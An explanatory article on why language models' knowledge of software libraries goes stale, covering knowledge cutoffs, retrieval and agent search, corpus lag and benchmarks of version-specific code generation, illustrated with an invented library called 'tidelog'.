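# How language models look up recent technical knowledge when their training data is out of date

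## What a model remembers and what it can look up

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including program code, by predicting what comes next. When it answers a question, it can draw on what it learned in training and on the text in its input. People keep using a model for months or years after its training ends. This delay hardly matters for a question about the French Revolution, but it often matters for software. The people who maintain a programming library (a package of ready-made code that other programs use) may rename, change or remove parts of it several times a year, and code that worked with the old version can fail on the new one. Many models can now make up for the delay by searching documentation, code and papers while they work.

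### What training leaves behind

Before a model can process text, a separate piece of software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Under the usual scheme common words stay whole and rare ones break up. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of "Leiden", which becomes "Lei" and "den", while "summer" remains a single token. The model's task is to estimate, for every token in its vocabulary, how likely that token is to come next. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is then a product of such estimates:

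$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token in position $j$ and $t_{<j}$ is all the tokens before it, so each factor is a prediction of one token from the earlier ones. The system writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the sequence and predicting again.

These estimates depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, divides the training of large models into three stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train the model to continue text from a vast general collection, mostly from the internet. They then improve it with more specialised material of textbook quality. Last, they turn it into an assistant, which involves work on its manner, reasoning and use of tools such as a search engine. Most of what a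 model can state about a programming library comes from the pretraining corpus, the text and code that the developers collected for the first stage.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights (also called parameters) alone, without information supplied in the prompt. People also call this the model's memory, which is slightly misleading because training pushes the weights towards whatever the corpus repeated often, rather than storing dated pages. A model can therefore reproduce the usual way of calling a popular function without being able to reliably identify where that usage came from or which version of the library it belonged to.

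Once training ends, a model's weights stop changing. Its knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of the training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page of specifications for programmers, lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026 for that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for the model of the same name. The training data keeps ageing after release. Anthropic plans to keep Fable 5.1 in service until at least September 2027, when its newest training data will be about fourteen months old.

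A model's cutoff is also less exact than a single date suggests. Anthropic distinguishes the end of a model's training data from its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, they are five months apart. Its specifications give a reliable cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. Other developers give no date. Jozefiak (2026), who tracks 20 models on the hobby site *How stale is your AI?*, could find a published cutoff for only ten of them in September 2026. For any particular library, the version a model has learned best (its effective cutoff) may be older than the stated cutoff implies.

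### What the model can read

The second source is the context, which is all the text the model can read while it produces its answer. This includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, any attached files, any search results, and the part of the answer the model has already written. In the formula above, the context is everything to the right of the vertical bar.

The context window limits how much text a model can process at once. Fable 5.1 has a window of one million tokens, which Anthropic equates to roughly 555,000 words. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and OpenAI caps the input at 922,000 and the output at 128,000. The two caps add up to the size of the window because input and output share it. Windows this large can hold several long manuals but not the documentation for every library a programmer might use, so a person or a piece of software has to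 choose what to include.

Text in the context doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without it unless someone adds it again.

In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5, released later that month, has a training cutoff of May 2026, so its weights contain nothing about the episode. Anthropic therefore put a short notice in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Willison (2026) reproduces the notice, which gives the dates and adds that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". It also instructs the model to check for newer information whenever it can search, which is sensible because the notice can go out of date.

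### A renamed function

Programming offers a cleaner example because you can run the answer to see whether it works. An invented Python library, `tidelog`, reads records from tide gauges, and for years its main function was `load_gauge`. Two months after a model's training cutoff, the maintainers release version 3.0, renaming the function `read_gauge` and removing the old name. A user who has just installed version 3.0 asks the model for code to open a file of measurements from Brest.

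With only the request in its context, the model writes:

```python
import tidelog
levels = tidelog.load_gauge("brest.csv")
```

The model's training data explains this answer. The tutorials, forum answers and public projects in it all used `tidelog.load_gauge`, so the weights give `load_gauge` a high probability after `tidelog.` and `read_gauge` a very low one. The model could produce `read_gauge` only by a lucky guess. The code looks as fluent as the model's other code, and nothing in it shows that the name is out of date. When the user runs it, Python stops with an error because the module `tidelog` has no attribute `load_gauge`.

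Now suppose that the user pastes the library's new documentation page above the same request. One line of the page states that `load_gauge` became `read_gauge` in version 3.0 and that the old name no longer works. The model writes:

```python
import tidelog
levels = tidelog.read_gauge("brest.csv")
```

The model's weights were the same for both answers. If $x$ is the request, $z$ the page and $y$ the code, the first answer came from $p(y \mid x)$ and the second from $p(y \mid x, z)$, and adding the page moved the probability from one name to the other. When new information in the context changes what a model does without changing its weights, this is called in-context adaptation. The change lasts only while the page is in the context. In a new conversation without the page, the model will probably use `load_gauge` again.

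Whether the old or the new name is correct depends on which version of the library the user has installed. Many projects stay on an old version for years. For a user who still runs `tidelog` 2, the answer from memory was right, and the answer from the new page would fail.

### From one lookup to repeated search

In the example, the user found the page. Retrieval automates this step. Software finds text outside the model and places it in the context before or while the model answers.

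Early systems searched once, before they began to answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a text generator to an index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of about a hundred words. For each question, the system fetched the few passages that matched best, attached them to the question and generated an answer. The researchers called the generator's weights its parametric memory and the index its non-parametric memory. Their name for the method, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, is still used. The method is appealing when a model's knowledge is stale because one can replace the index with a newer one without changing the weights. However, a single lookup is of little use when its results show that the system should have searched for something else. Later systems therefore alternated between lookups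 and reasoning, at first by following instructions in their prompts. More recently, as *Search-E1* (2026) recounts, researchers have trained the model itself to decide when and how to search. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the resulting loop. In each turn, the model writes out what information is still missing and composes a query, and a search program returns a set of passages, which join the context for the next turn. When the model judges that it has enough information, it stops searching and answers.

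Much of this searching now happens inside coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, running commands and often searching the web. Van Duijn and colleagues describe agents of this general type as a model plus a "harness", ordinary program code that assembles the context, carries out the tool calls the model requests and feeds back the results, without a person steering each step. Tao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* that retrieval and writing become interdependent on a whole software project, since an edit can change what the agent needs to find next. An agent with the `tidelog` task might open the project's list of dependencies, find version 3.0 there, write `load_gauge` anyway, run the program and get the error. The error message then enters the context,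 and the next search can start from it. A model that only answers questions in a chat window doesn't see the error unless the user reports it.

### Where looking things up can go wrong

The mathematics of the 2020 system is a handy way to see why a lookup can fail even when a good page exists. Lewis and colleagues computed the probability of an answer as, in simplified form,

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_{\eta}(z \mid x)\, p_{\theta}(y \mid x, z)$$

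where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives to passage $z$, and the second is the probability that the generator produces $y$ after reading it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retriever gives the new `tidelog` page a weight of 0.7 and an old tutorial 0.3, and that the generator writes `read_gauge` with probability 0.9 after the page and 0.05 after the tutorial. The correct name then comes out with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.65. Exchange the two retrieval weights and the figure falls to about 0.31, although the generator is as good a reader as before. Present-day agents do not compute this sum. They put the passages into one context and write from all of them together. But finding the page and using it remain separate abilities.

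The formula assumes that the system always looks something up, which an agent may not do, and it has no term for whether the passage is true. Adding these two conditions, and separating the search from the choice among its results, gives five steps. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 59% of the time. The real odds will differ, because the steps are not independent and an agent that runs its code can try again, but the process can still be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable.

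1. Noticing the need. The model has to treat its own `load_gauge` as doubtful and check it. Had the library stayed the same, skipping the search would have cost nothing and saved time. The trouble is that the two situations look alike until someone checks.
2. Searching. A query has to reach the page. "tidelog load_gauge example" is a natural thing to type, and because it contains the old name it will mostly bring up pages from before the change.
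3. Selecting. The notes for version 3.0 may turn up among a dozen older tutorials, some of them longer and clearer. The agent needs the page for the installed version, which is not always the newest page.
4. Following the source. Even with the right page in the context, the weights still favour `load_gauge`, and the model may write it. Researchers call this kind of disagreement a context-memory conflict.
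5. The source being right. Documentation contains mistakes, maintainers forget to update it, and an attacker can publish a page that recommends harmful code. If the page gives the new name as `read_guage`, a model that has done everything else correctly will copy the misspelling.

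## Why training data lags behind a fast-moving field

To build a pretraining corpus, developers collect web pages, remove duplicates, filter out text they consider poor or harmful, and decide how much of each kind of material to include. They then spend months more training, testing and releasing the model. Nearly every stage disadvantages recent technical writing. Some of it never enters the corpus, and what does enter is often far outnumbered by older pages about the same subject.

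### From the web to the corpus

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The non-profit organisation that runs it regularly adds a new batch of pages (a "dump"), collected by a crawler, a program that visits pages and saves copies. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. In the sample used by *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 9.5% of sites disallow Common Crawl's crawler and 4.0% disallow Google's search crawler. The share of pages whose sites block OpenAI's crawler GPTBot rose after it was announced in summer 2023, while the share blocking Google stayed level. These figures cover websites in general, and blocking may be rarer among documentation sites because maintainers usually want people to find their documentation.

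Fewer sites block the programs that fetch pages in response to a user's question than block training crawlers. OpenAI's program is disallowed by 6.5% of sites and Anthropic's by 6.1%. A model with a search tool can therefore reach some pages that a training crawl missed.

Other material is out of reach even when nobody blocks crawlers. A crawler doesn't buy subscriptions or log in to a company's internal documentation. Most research papers are PDF files, and software that extracts their text often garbles formulas, tables and two-column pages. Public question-and-answer sites used to make up for some of this, because a programmer who ran into a changed function would post the error message and somebody else would post the fix. Many programmers now ask a chatbot instead, so the fix stays in a private conversation. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow, the best-known of these sites,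 has dropped steeply since late 2022. It is hard to estimate how much recent technical knowledge is missed in these ways, because nobody can easily count pages that a crawler never saw.

Filtering also removes technical text. C4, a widely used open corpus, comes from a single Common Crawl dump of April 2019. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) note in *Dated Data* that C4's filters discarded documents containing code, along with obscene words and boilerplate. A rule against code removes entire programming tutorials. Developers of current models describe their filters only in general terms. For example, Anthropic (2026) says that it cleaned the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 with several methods, including deduplication and classification. The data also included text generated by other models. If an older model writes about a library from memory, it may well describe an old interface,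 and that description then enters the new corpus.

After filtering, developers decide on the mixture of sources, including how many times to repeat each one. The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, includes its copy of Wikipedia three times. A developer could also repeat new documentation, but would first have to separate it from the old, and many web pages carry no reliable date.

### When old pages outnumber new ones

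Suppose that version 3.0 of `tidelog` had come out three months before the training data ended, instead of two months after. For the previous 60 months, people had published 100 pages a month that use `load_gauge`. The new version attracts more interest, and 150 pages a month use `read_gauge`. If the crawler finds every page and the old ones stay online, the new name's share of the pages is

$$\frac{150 \times 3}{100 \times 60 + 150 \times 3} = \frac{450}{6450} \approx 7\%.$$

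A model that reproduced these proportions would write `read_gauge` about one time in fourteen. If the software around it always picked the most likely name, it would never write `read_gauge`. The developer would have to repeat each new page about 13 times to give the two names equal weight. At 150 new-style pages a month, the new name would take 40 months to catch up, assuming nobody publishes another page with the old one. If people keep publishing 50 old-style pages a month, which is plausible while projects stay on version 2, it would take 60 months.

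Real models don't copy proportions so mechanically. If a prompt mentions version 3.0, the model should be more likely to use the new name, provided enough of the new pages also mention the version. But if a user simply asks for code to open a file, the model has no such clue and will usually use the old name.

### How often a model must see a fact

A new name can also appear so rarely in the training data that the model barely learns it. Researchers study this by planting invented facts in training text a known number of times and testing the model afterwards. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose across the tested levels between about 10 and 100 exposures. Learning took more exposures in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), which tested 360-million-parameter models with multiple-choice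 questions about invented facts. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

The two ranges differ by about a factor of ten, but the disagreement is less serious than it looks because the models, texts and tests were different and recall improves gradually. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear point at which a model has learned a fact, so it measures recall as a function of the number of encounters. The evidence that recall improves with frequency is stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this pattern appears early in training.

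All these experiments count exposures to the fact itself, but a page about a library may not contain that fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests this as a possible reason why Kandpal and colleagues saw much slower learning in their 2023 work with natural text. They counted mentions of a person or thing, including mentions that left out the fact. Similarly, a news item announcing `tidelog` 3.0 doesn't help a model learn about `read_gauge` unless it includes that name.

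Training methods that save compute can increase the number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact. *What the Loss Curve Misses* compares ordinary 16-bit arithmetic with a 4-bit format that requires less compute. Models trained in 4 bits needed about 1.3 times as many exposures to natural text to reach the same recall, even after the researchers removed the rounding error at test time. Average prediction error on a sample of web text, the usual measure of training progress, could not directly show this drop in recall because the sample contained none of the facts planted in the training data.

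Commercial models are far larger than the ones in such experiments and probably need fewer exposures, but the results are still a rough guide to two kinds of failure. With 450 pages that use `read_gauge`, a model has a fair chance of learning that the name exists, but it can still fail because 6,000 pages use the old name. A library one-hundredth as popular would have only four or five pages with the new name, and the model would probably not learn it at all.

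A model can hold newer knowledge and still answer with older knowledge. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions whose answers had changed several times between 2000 and 2023, most of them after 2019, and scored models' replies against the correct answers for each year. Meta's Llama 2 gave answers that best matched 2019, though its training data ended in September 2022. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (gave it a short round of extra training) on 2022 answers to questions it already had some chance of getting right. Its score on different questions, judged by the 2022 answers, rose by up to 62%. The fine-tuning didn't include the answers to those questions, so much of the newer knowledge must have been in the weights already. Naming the year in the prompt and adding a few up-to-date examples also helped, though less.

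### Finding an effective cutoff

If a model's knowledge of a subject centres on an earlier date than its stated cutoff, it should be possible to measure that date. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained small models on Common Crawl text from 2013, 2016 and 2020 and tested them on news sentences from 2011. The later the training text, the worse the model predicted the sentences. Cheng and colleagues later used this effect to estimate the date of a model's knowledge, by looking for the date whose text the model predicts best.

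Their measure is perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(t_j \mid t_{<j})\right)^{-1/n}$$

The product is the probability of the text from the previous section, and the exponent turns it into an average per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. In an invented passage of ten tokens, suppose the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.5. If the tenth is a familiar name with a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.9. If the page has been updated with a different name, which the model gives a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is about 2.5. A single changed word therefore has a faint effect on perplexity, which becomes clear over thousands of documents.

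The researchers downloaded monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, covering April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values, which come from oddities such as an article that briefly became a redirect, and averaged the rest. They then rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 to compare the shapes of different models' curves. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Some curves have a broad trough instead of a sharp dip, so the researchers advise treating the result as a range of dates.

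A similar test used New York Times articles, which accumulate over time and seldom change, with a separate set of 500 for each month up to July 2020. For models trained on the Pile, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when that corpus ends, so the method correctly identified a known cutoff. Common Crawl has since removed the newspaper's articles from recent dumps over copyright and stopped collecting them.

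The Wikipedia results were less orderly. Models trained only on the Pile best predicted article versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA data and models, included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet its model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Its effective cutoff was therefore more than three years earlier than the date of its Wikipedia copy. Pythia models from 460 million to 12 billion parameters all had the same effective cutoff, as one would expect if the cause lies in the data rather than in model size.

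Cheng and colleagues looked for the cause by indexing nearly four trillion tokens of training text. For each article, they retrieved the ten closest matches in a corpus, kept those that differed from at least one version of the article by less than 20% of their characters, and assigned each match to the month whose version it resembled most. In RedPajama, more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from before 2023, and most of it dated from around the perplexity minimum. Two faults in the pipeline had let in this older text.

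Imperfect deduplication was one cause of the lag, because each duplicate left in the training data exposes the model to the old version of a text again. The programs that remove duplicates look for identical or nearly identical text, and trivial differences can make them miss a copy. The corpus behind the Falcon models contained two copies of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers. C4 contained two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differed only in line breaks. Even exact copies remained in RedPajama, which had the same text about Adam Sandler ten times. The Falcon team had excluded wikipedia.org, but copies of its articles remained in the corpus because other websites republish them.

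The other fault was in Common Crawl itself. A dump from 2023 contains whatever the crawler found online that year, including copies of 2016 versions of articles. Adding newer dumps therefore adds both new pages and more copies of old ones. Old tutorials should also accumulate copies, because they stay online for years and other sites copy them, while a new documentation page at first exists in only one place. The `tidelog` calculation counted each old page once, so it overstated the new name's share of the data.

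Better deduplication alone would not solve the problem. The Pile deliberately repeated the March 2020 Wikipedia, and deduplicating the dataset to train a version of Pythia removed that repetition. The sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, because repeating the right version of Wikipedia had kept the model current.

### Measurements since 2024

The models tested in *Dated Data* are now outdated, and its method requires the probability of every token in a text, which companies with closed models generally don't provide. More recently, researchers have instead asked models questions about dated events. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) put 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 to a range of models, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used a statistical method to find dates where the average score drops. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight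 model from OpenAI, the drop came in September 2023, about ten months before the cutoff they list as stated by OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, had two drops. It averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Asking the models directly for their cutoffs didn't help, and Grok 4 gave a date about a year too early.

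Pęzik and colleagues suggest that double drops may reflect separate phases of training. But in their results, models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, have a drop dated either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase within a week of each other. It seems more likely that the questions changed around that date, or that the news coverage crawlers could reach did. The final drops vary much more from model to model and are better evidence.

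The most recent measurement is more favorable to developers. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026 about facts that became public that month, such as interest-rate decisions and share prices. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines and then stays at a low level, and they took the first month at the low level as the boundary of the model's knowledge. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, the boundary was in the month of the stated cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra it was in June 2026, two months after OpenAI's stated cutoff, and for the older GPT-5.6 Sol it was four months after its own. OpenAI has disclosed that it collected some of Astra's training data as late as August 2026.

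This result is consistent with *Dated Data* because the two tests measure different things. A question about the share price at the end of May 2026 has never had a different correct answer, and thousands of sites report market news on the day. When a function is renamed, however, the old name used to be correct, and at first only a handful of pages mention the new one. The financial boundary is therefore close to a best case, and Astra may not know a library as it stood in June 2026.

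Even in finance, a model's knowledge becomes sparser before it ends. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall on facts from October 2025, eight months before its boundary. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37% on facts from January 2025 and 27% on facts from February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The last five months of its training data seem to have added little to its knowledge. The February boundary is less certain than the others, since repeatedly resampling the questions gave dates from July 2024 to April 2025.

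### How old current models' knowledge is

Even if a model learned everything up to its stated cutoff, its knowledge would be months old on the day of release. The table lists published cutoffs, with ages in completed months. Where a developer names only a month, the count starts at the end of that month. The previous section gave the dates for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, except Astra's release date. Other cutoffs come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Models overview*, and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Google gives the cutoff of Gemma 4, an open-weight model, and Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* gives its release date. The exact release dates of Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the two Haiku models come from Li and colleagues.

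| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Age at release (months) | Age on 5 December 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 | 10 |
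| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable) | 15 October 2025 | 7 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | 3 April 2026 | 14 | 22 |

Switching from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 on its release day reduced the age of the model's knowledge from seven months to two. A newer model doesn't always have a later cutoff. Fable 5.2 has the same June 2026 cutoff as Fable 5.1, and Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Developers can continue pretraining an existing model on newer text, but users keep the old weights until the developers release the new version.

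The table gives one date for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google DeepMind warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop much earlier, at January 2025, as it does for the Gemini 3 family as a whole. In those domains, its knowledge was 19 months old at release and is now 22 months old. The warning doesn't name the domains, so a programmer can't tell from it which of the two dates applies to a given library.

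## What outdated knowledge does to generated code

Code written for the wrong version of a library may crash, as the call to `load_gauge` did. It may also run but return the wrong result, or return the right result through an old function that the maintainers plan to remove. A crash is usually the easiest of these to deal with, because the error message shows where to look.

Switching to the newest model doesn't solve the problem, because many projects stay on old library versions. A project's dependency list often specifies one exact version of each library, so a model used on many projects has to write code for several versions of the same library without mixing them up.

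### A test of 29 library versions

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models do this with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and NumPy and SciPy, two numerical libraries. It covers the nine or ten versions of each library that developers use most, based on about 70,000 dependency lists from public projects.

A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, parameters and rules through which other programs use it. The researchers also use "API" for a single function, method or class. They call an API stable if it has the same name and parameters in every version tested, and evolving if the maintainers added, removed or changed it between those versions. Both `load_gauge` and `read_gauge` would count as evolving. Evolving APIs make up between 33% and 71% of the total, depending on the library. A function that kept its name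 and parameters but began to return different results would still count as stable.

There are three tasks. In API calling, the researchers remove one call from real code in a project that pins the library to a known version, and the model fills the gap. In API identification, the model gets a version number, the first part of a name, such as `scipy.fft.`, and a description, such as "Compute the inverse fast Hankel transform". It has to supply the rest of the name, here `ifht`. In signature recall, the model gets a function's full name and a version number, and writes out its parameters from memory.

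API calling comes in four levels, which differ in what the researchers add to the code around the gap.

| Level | Added to the surrounding code | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The function's name |
| L1 | A description of the function, with its name removed | The function's name |
| L2 | The same description and the library version | The function's name |
| L3 | The function's name and the library version | The parameters |

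The researchers score each answer by comparing it with the correct name or parameter list. They don't run the code, so their results show how often a model picks the wrong call but not how often the program would crash.

### Classes of error and a combined score

Because the researchers know which names exist in each version, a program can sort every wrong answer. Suppose the project uses `tidelog` 3.0 and the correct answer is `read_gauge`. The answer `read_station` is invalid because it is the invented name of a different function in version 3.0. `load_gauge` is anachronistic because it was in an earlier version but is not in 3.0. `open_gauge` is unknown because it has never been in any version. A call can also be anachronistic because it is too new, like `read_gauge` in a project that still uses version 2. Parameters have the same classes except invalid.

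Function names from the wrong version were rare. For GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, they made up at most 1.1% of answers about evolving APIs in any library, while invalid names made up 5% to 13%. Cipollone and colleagues think that uncertain models fall back on common functions that exist in most versions. Parameters from the wrong version were more common, making up about 4% to 14% of those listed in signature recall, depending on the model and library. The rate was much lower when models filled gaps in code, probably because they could leave out uncertain parameters.

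The researchers combine the results into a Software Evolution Understanding Score, or SEUS:

$$\text{SEUS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell,\,t}\left(\mathbb{E}_v[B_v] - 0.5\,\text{Std}_v(E_v) - 0.5\,A_{\ell,t}\right), \qquad B_v = \frac{2S_vE_v}{S_v+E_v}$$

For library version $v$, $S_v$ is the score on stable APIs and $E_v$ is the score on evolving APIs. $B_v$ is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either score is low. $\mathbb{E}_v$ averages $B_v$ over the versions. The first penalty is half the standard deviation of the evolving-API scores across versions. The second is half of $A_{\ell,t}$, the percentage of anachronistic answers for library $\ell$ and task $t$. The sum runs over all $N$ combinations of library and task.

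A hypothetical model that scores 90 on stable APIs and 80 on evolving ones has a harmonic mean of 84.7. If its evolving scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, it loses 3 points, and if 4% of its answers are anachronistic, it loses another 2, which gives it a SEUS of about 80. Using the harmonic mean makes little difference here, since the ordinary average of 90 and 80 is 85. With scores of 90 and 40, the harmonic mean would be 55 and the ordinary average 65.

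When the researchers tried 25 combinations of penalty weights, including zero for both, the order of the models barely changed. SEUS therefore mostly measures accuracy, and the separate scores for stable and evolving APIs are more informative.

### Lower scores on evolving APIs

All 13 models scored lower on evolving APIs than on stable ones, by 5.6 to 12.6 points overall. The table shows six of them.

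| Model | Stable | Evolving | Gap | SEUS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

The gap is about half as large for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-4.1, so newer models are improving. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

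The accuracy gap between stable and evolving APIs is much larger in newer library versions, which the averages don't show. On PyTorch, GPT-5.1's gap grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest, and Sonnet 4.6's grew from 5.6 to 11.5, while accuracy on stable APIs stayed nearly flat. The three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 declined almost in parallel, which suggests that a larger model trained on the same data starts higher but loses about as much. But GPT-4.1 and several weaker models did slightly better on evolving APIs than on stable ones when filling in missing NumPy code.

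Adding a description of the function (L0 to L1) raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Much of the gain probably comes from clarifying what the programmer wanted to do next, which the code around a gap often doesn't reveal. The researchers present the gain as a benefit of documentation, but the description leaves out the function's name and parameters, which a real documentation page would include, so this comparison doesn't test their effect.

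Adding the version number to the prompt (L1 to L2) made almost no difference. On PyTorch's evolving APIs, it changed accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers conclude that current models are largely "version-oblivious". This comparison alone doesn't prove that, because so few of the wrong names were anachronistic that the version number could have prevented few errors. Signature recall is better evidence, because models still list parameters from other versions even though the prompt always includes the version.

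Earlier work on smaller models found similar results. In *LibEvolutionEval*, Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini complete code that used Matplotlib, a plotting library. A comment naming the version raised its score for correct calls from 52.5 to 53.1. Adding excerpts from that version's documentation raised it to 66.7. The set-up favoured retrieval because another model wrote each search query after seeing the correct answer, but the version number was also correct and barely raised the score.

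### Missing versions and mixed versions

Early training cutoffs don't fully explain the models' lower scores on newer library versions. Cipollone and colleagues compared each version's release date with the models' stated cutoffs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than all 29 versions, but they still did worse on evolving APIs. Their gap was already visible in the oldest versions and grew towards the newest. For models whose cutoffs fall within the range of release dates, accuracy on evolving APIs dropped by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

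The researchers also argue that if nearness to the cutoff were the cause, scores on stable APIs would have fallen too. This argument is less convincing because a stable function looks the same in old and new code, so a model can use it correctly in the latest version even if its training data doesn't include that version.

The paper's explanation is that newer versions had less time to accumulate example code before training, as with `read_gauge`, which had 450 pages compared with 6,000 for `load_gauge`. A later cutoff therefore adds missing versions but doesn't solve the separate problem of mixed versions in the training data.

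The effect of missing versions is clearer in Rust, a programming language that has a new release about every six weeks. In *RustEvo²*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 588 changes to Rust's standard library and 15 popular add-on libraries. A language model turned each change into a programming task with tests, and the researchers ran the resulting code. They then compared five models on 204 tasks based on changes from July to October 2023, which they treated as before the models' cutoffs, and 220 based on changes from September 2024 to January 2025, after all the cutoffs. On average, the models solved 56.1% of the earlier tasks and 32.5% of the later ones.

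The two sets contain different tasks, so the cutoff may not explain all of that 23.6-point difference. When Liang and colleagues put information about the relevant function in the prompt, the models solved 70.9% of the earlier tasks but 41.4% of the later ones. The researchers suggest that models make better use of information about functions they already know, but the later tasks may also be harder. Either way, models needed help even with changes that their training data should have covered.

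### Answering without tools

In the main LibEvoBench tests, models had to answer without searching, running code or reasoning first. Coding agents can do all three, so the scores may underestimate how well a model performs in practice.

Cipollone and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that even an agent writes hundreds of library calls per file in a single pass, that it looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and that an outdated call that still runs doesn't prompt a lookup. They also repeated the PyTorch tests with reasoning turned on for three models. Scores rose, but the gap on evolving APIs still widened at about the same rate. GPT-5.1's gap, for example, grew from 5.2 to 21.7 points. They also gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool, which it never used in 16,444 attempts.

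The defence is persuasive for calls that run, but weaker for calls that crash, because an agent that runs its code would see the error and could correct it. LibEvoBench didn't test complete agents, so it is best read as a measure of the first draft.

### Code that crashes and code that runs

In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) measured how much error messages help models. They wrote 328 Python problems about changes in 26 libraries, named the required version in each prompt, and ran the models' answers. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved only about half the problems on the first attempt.

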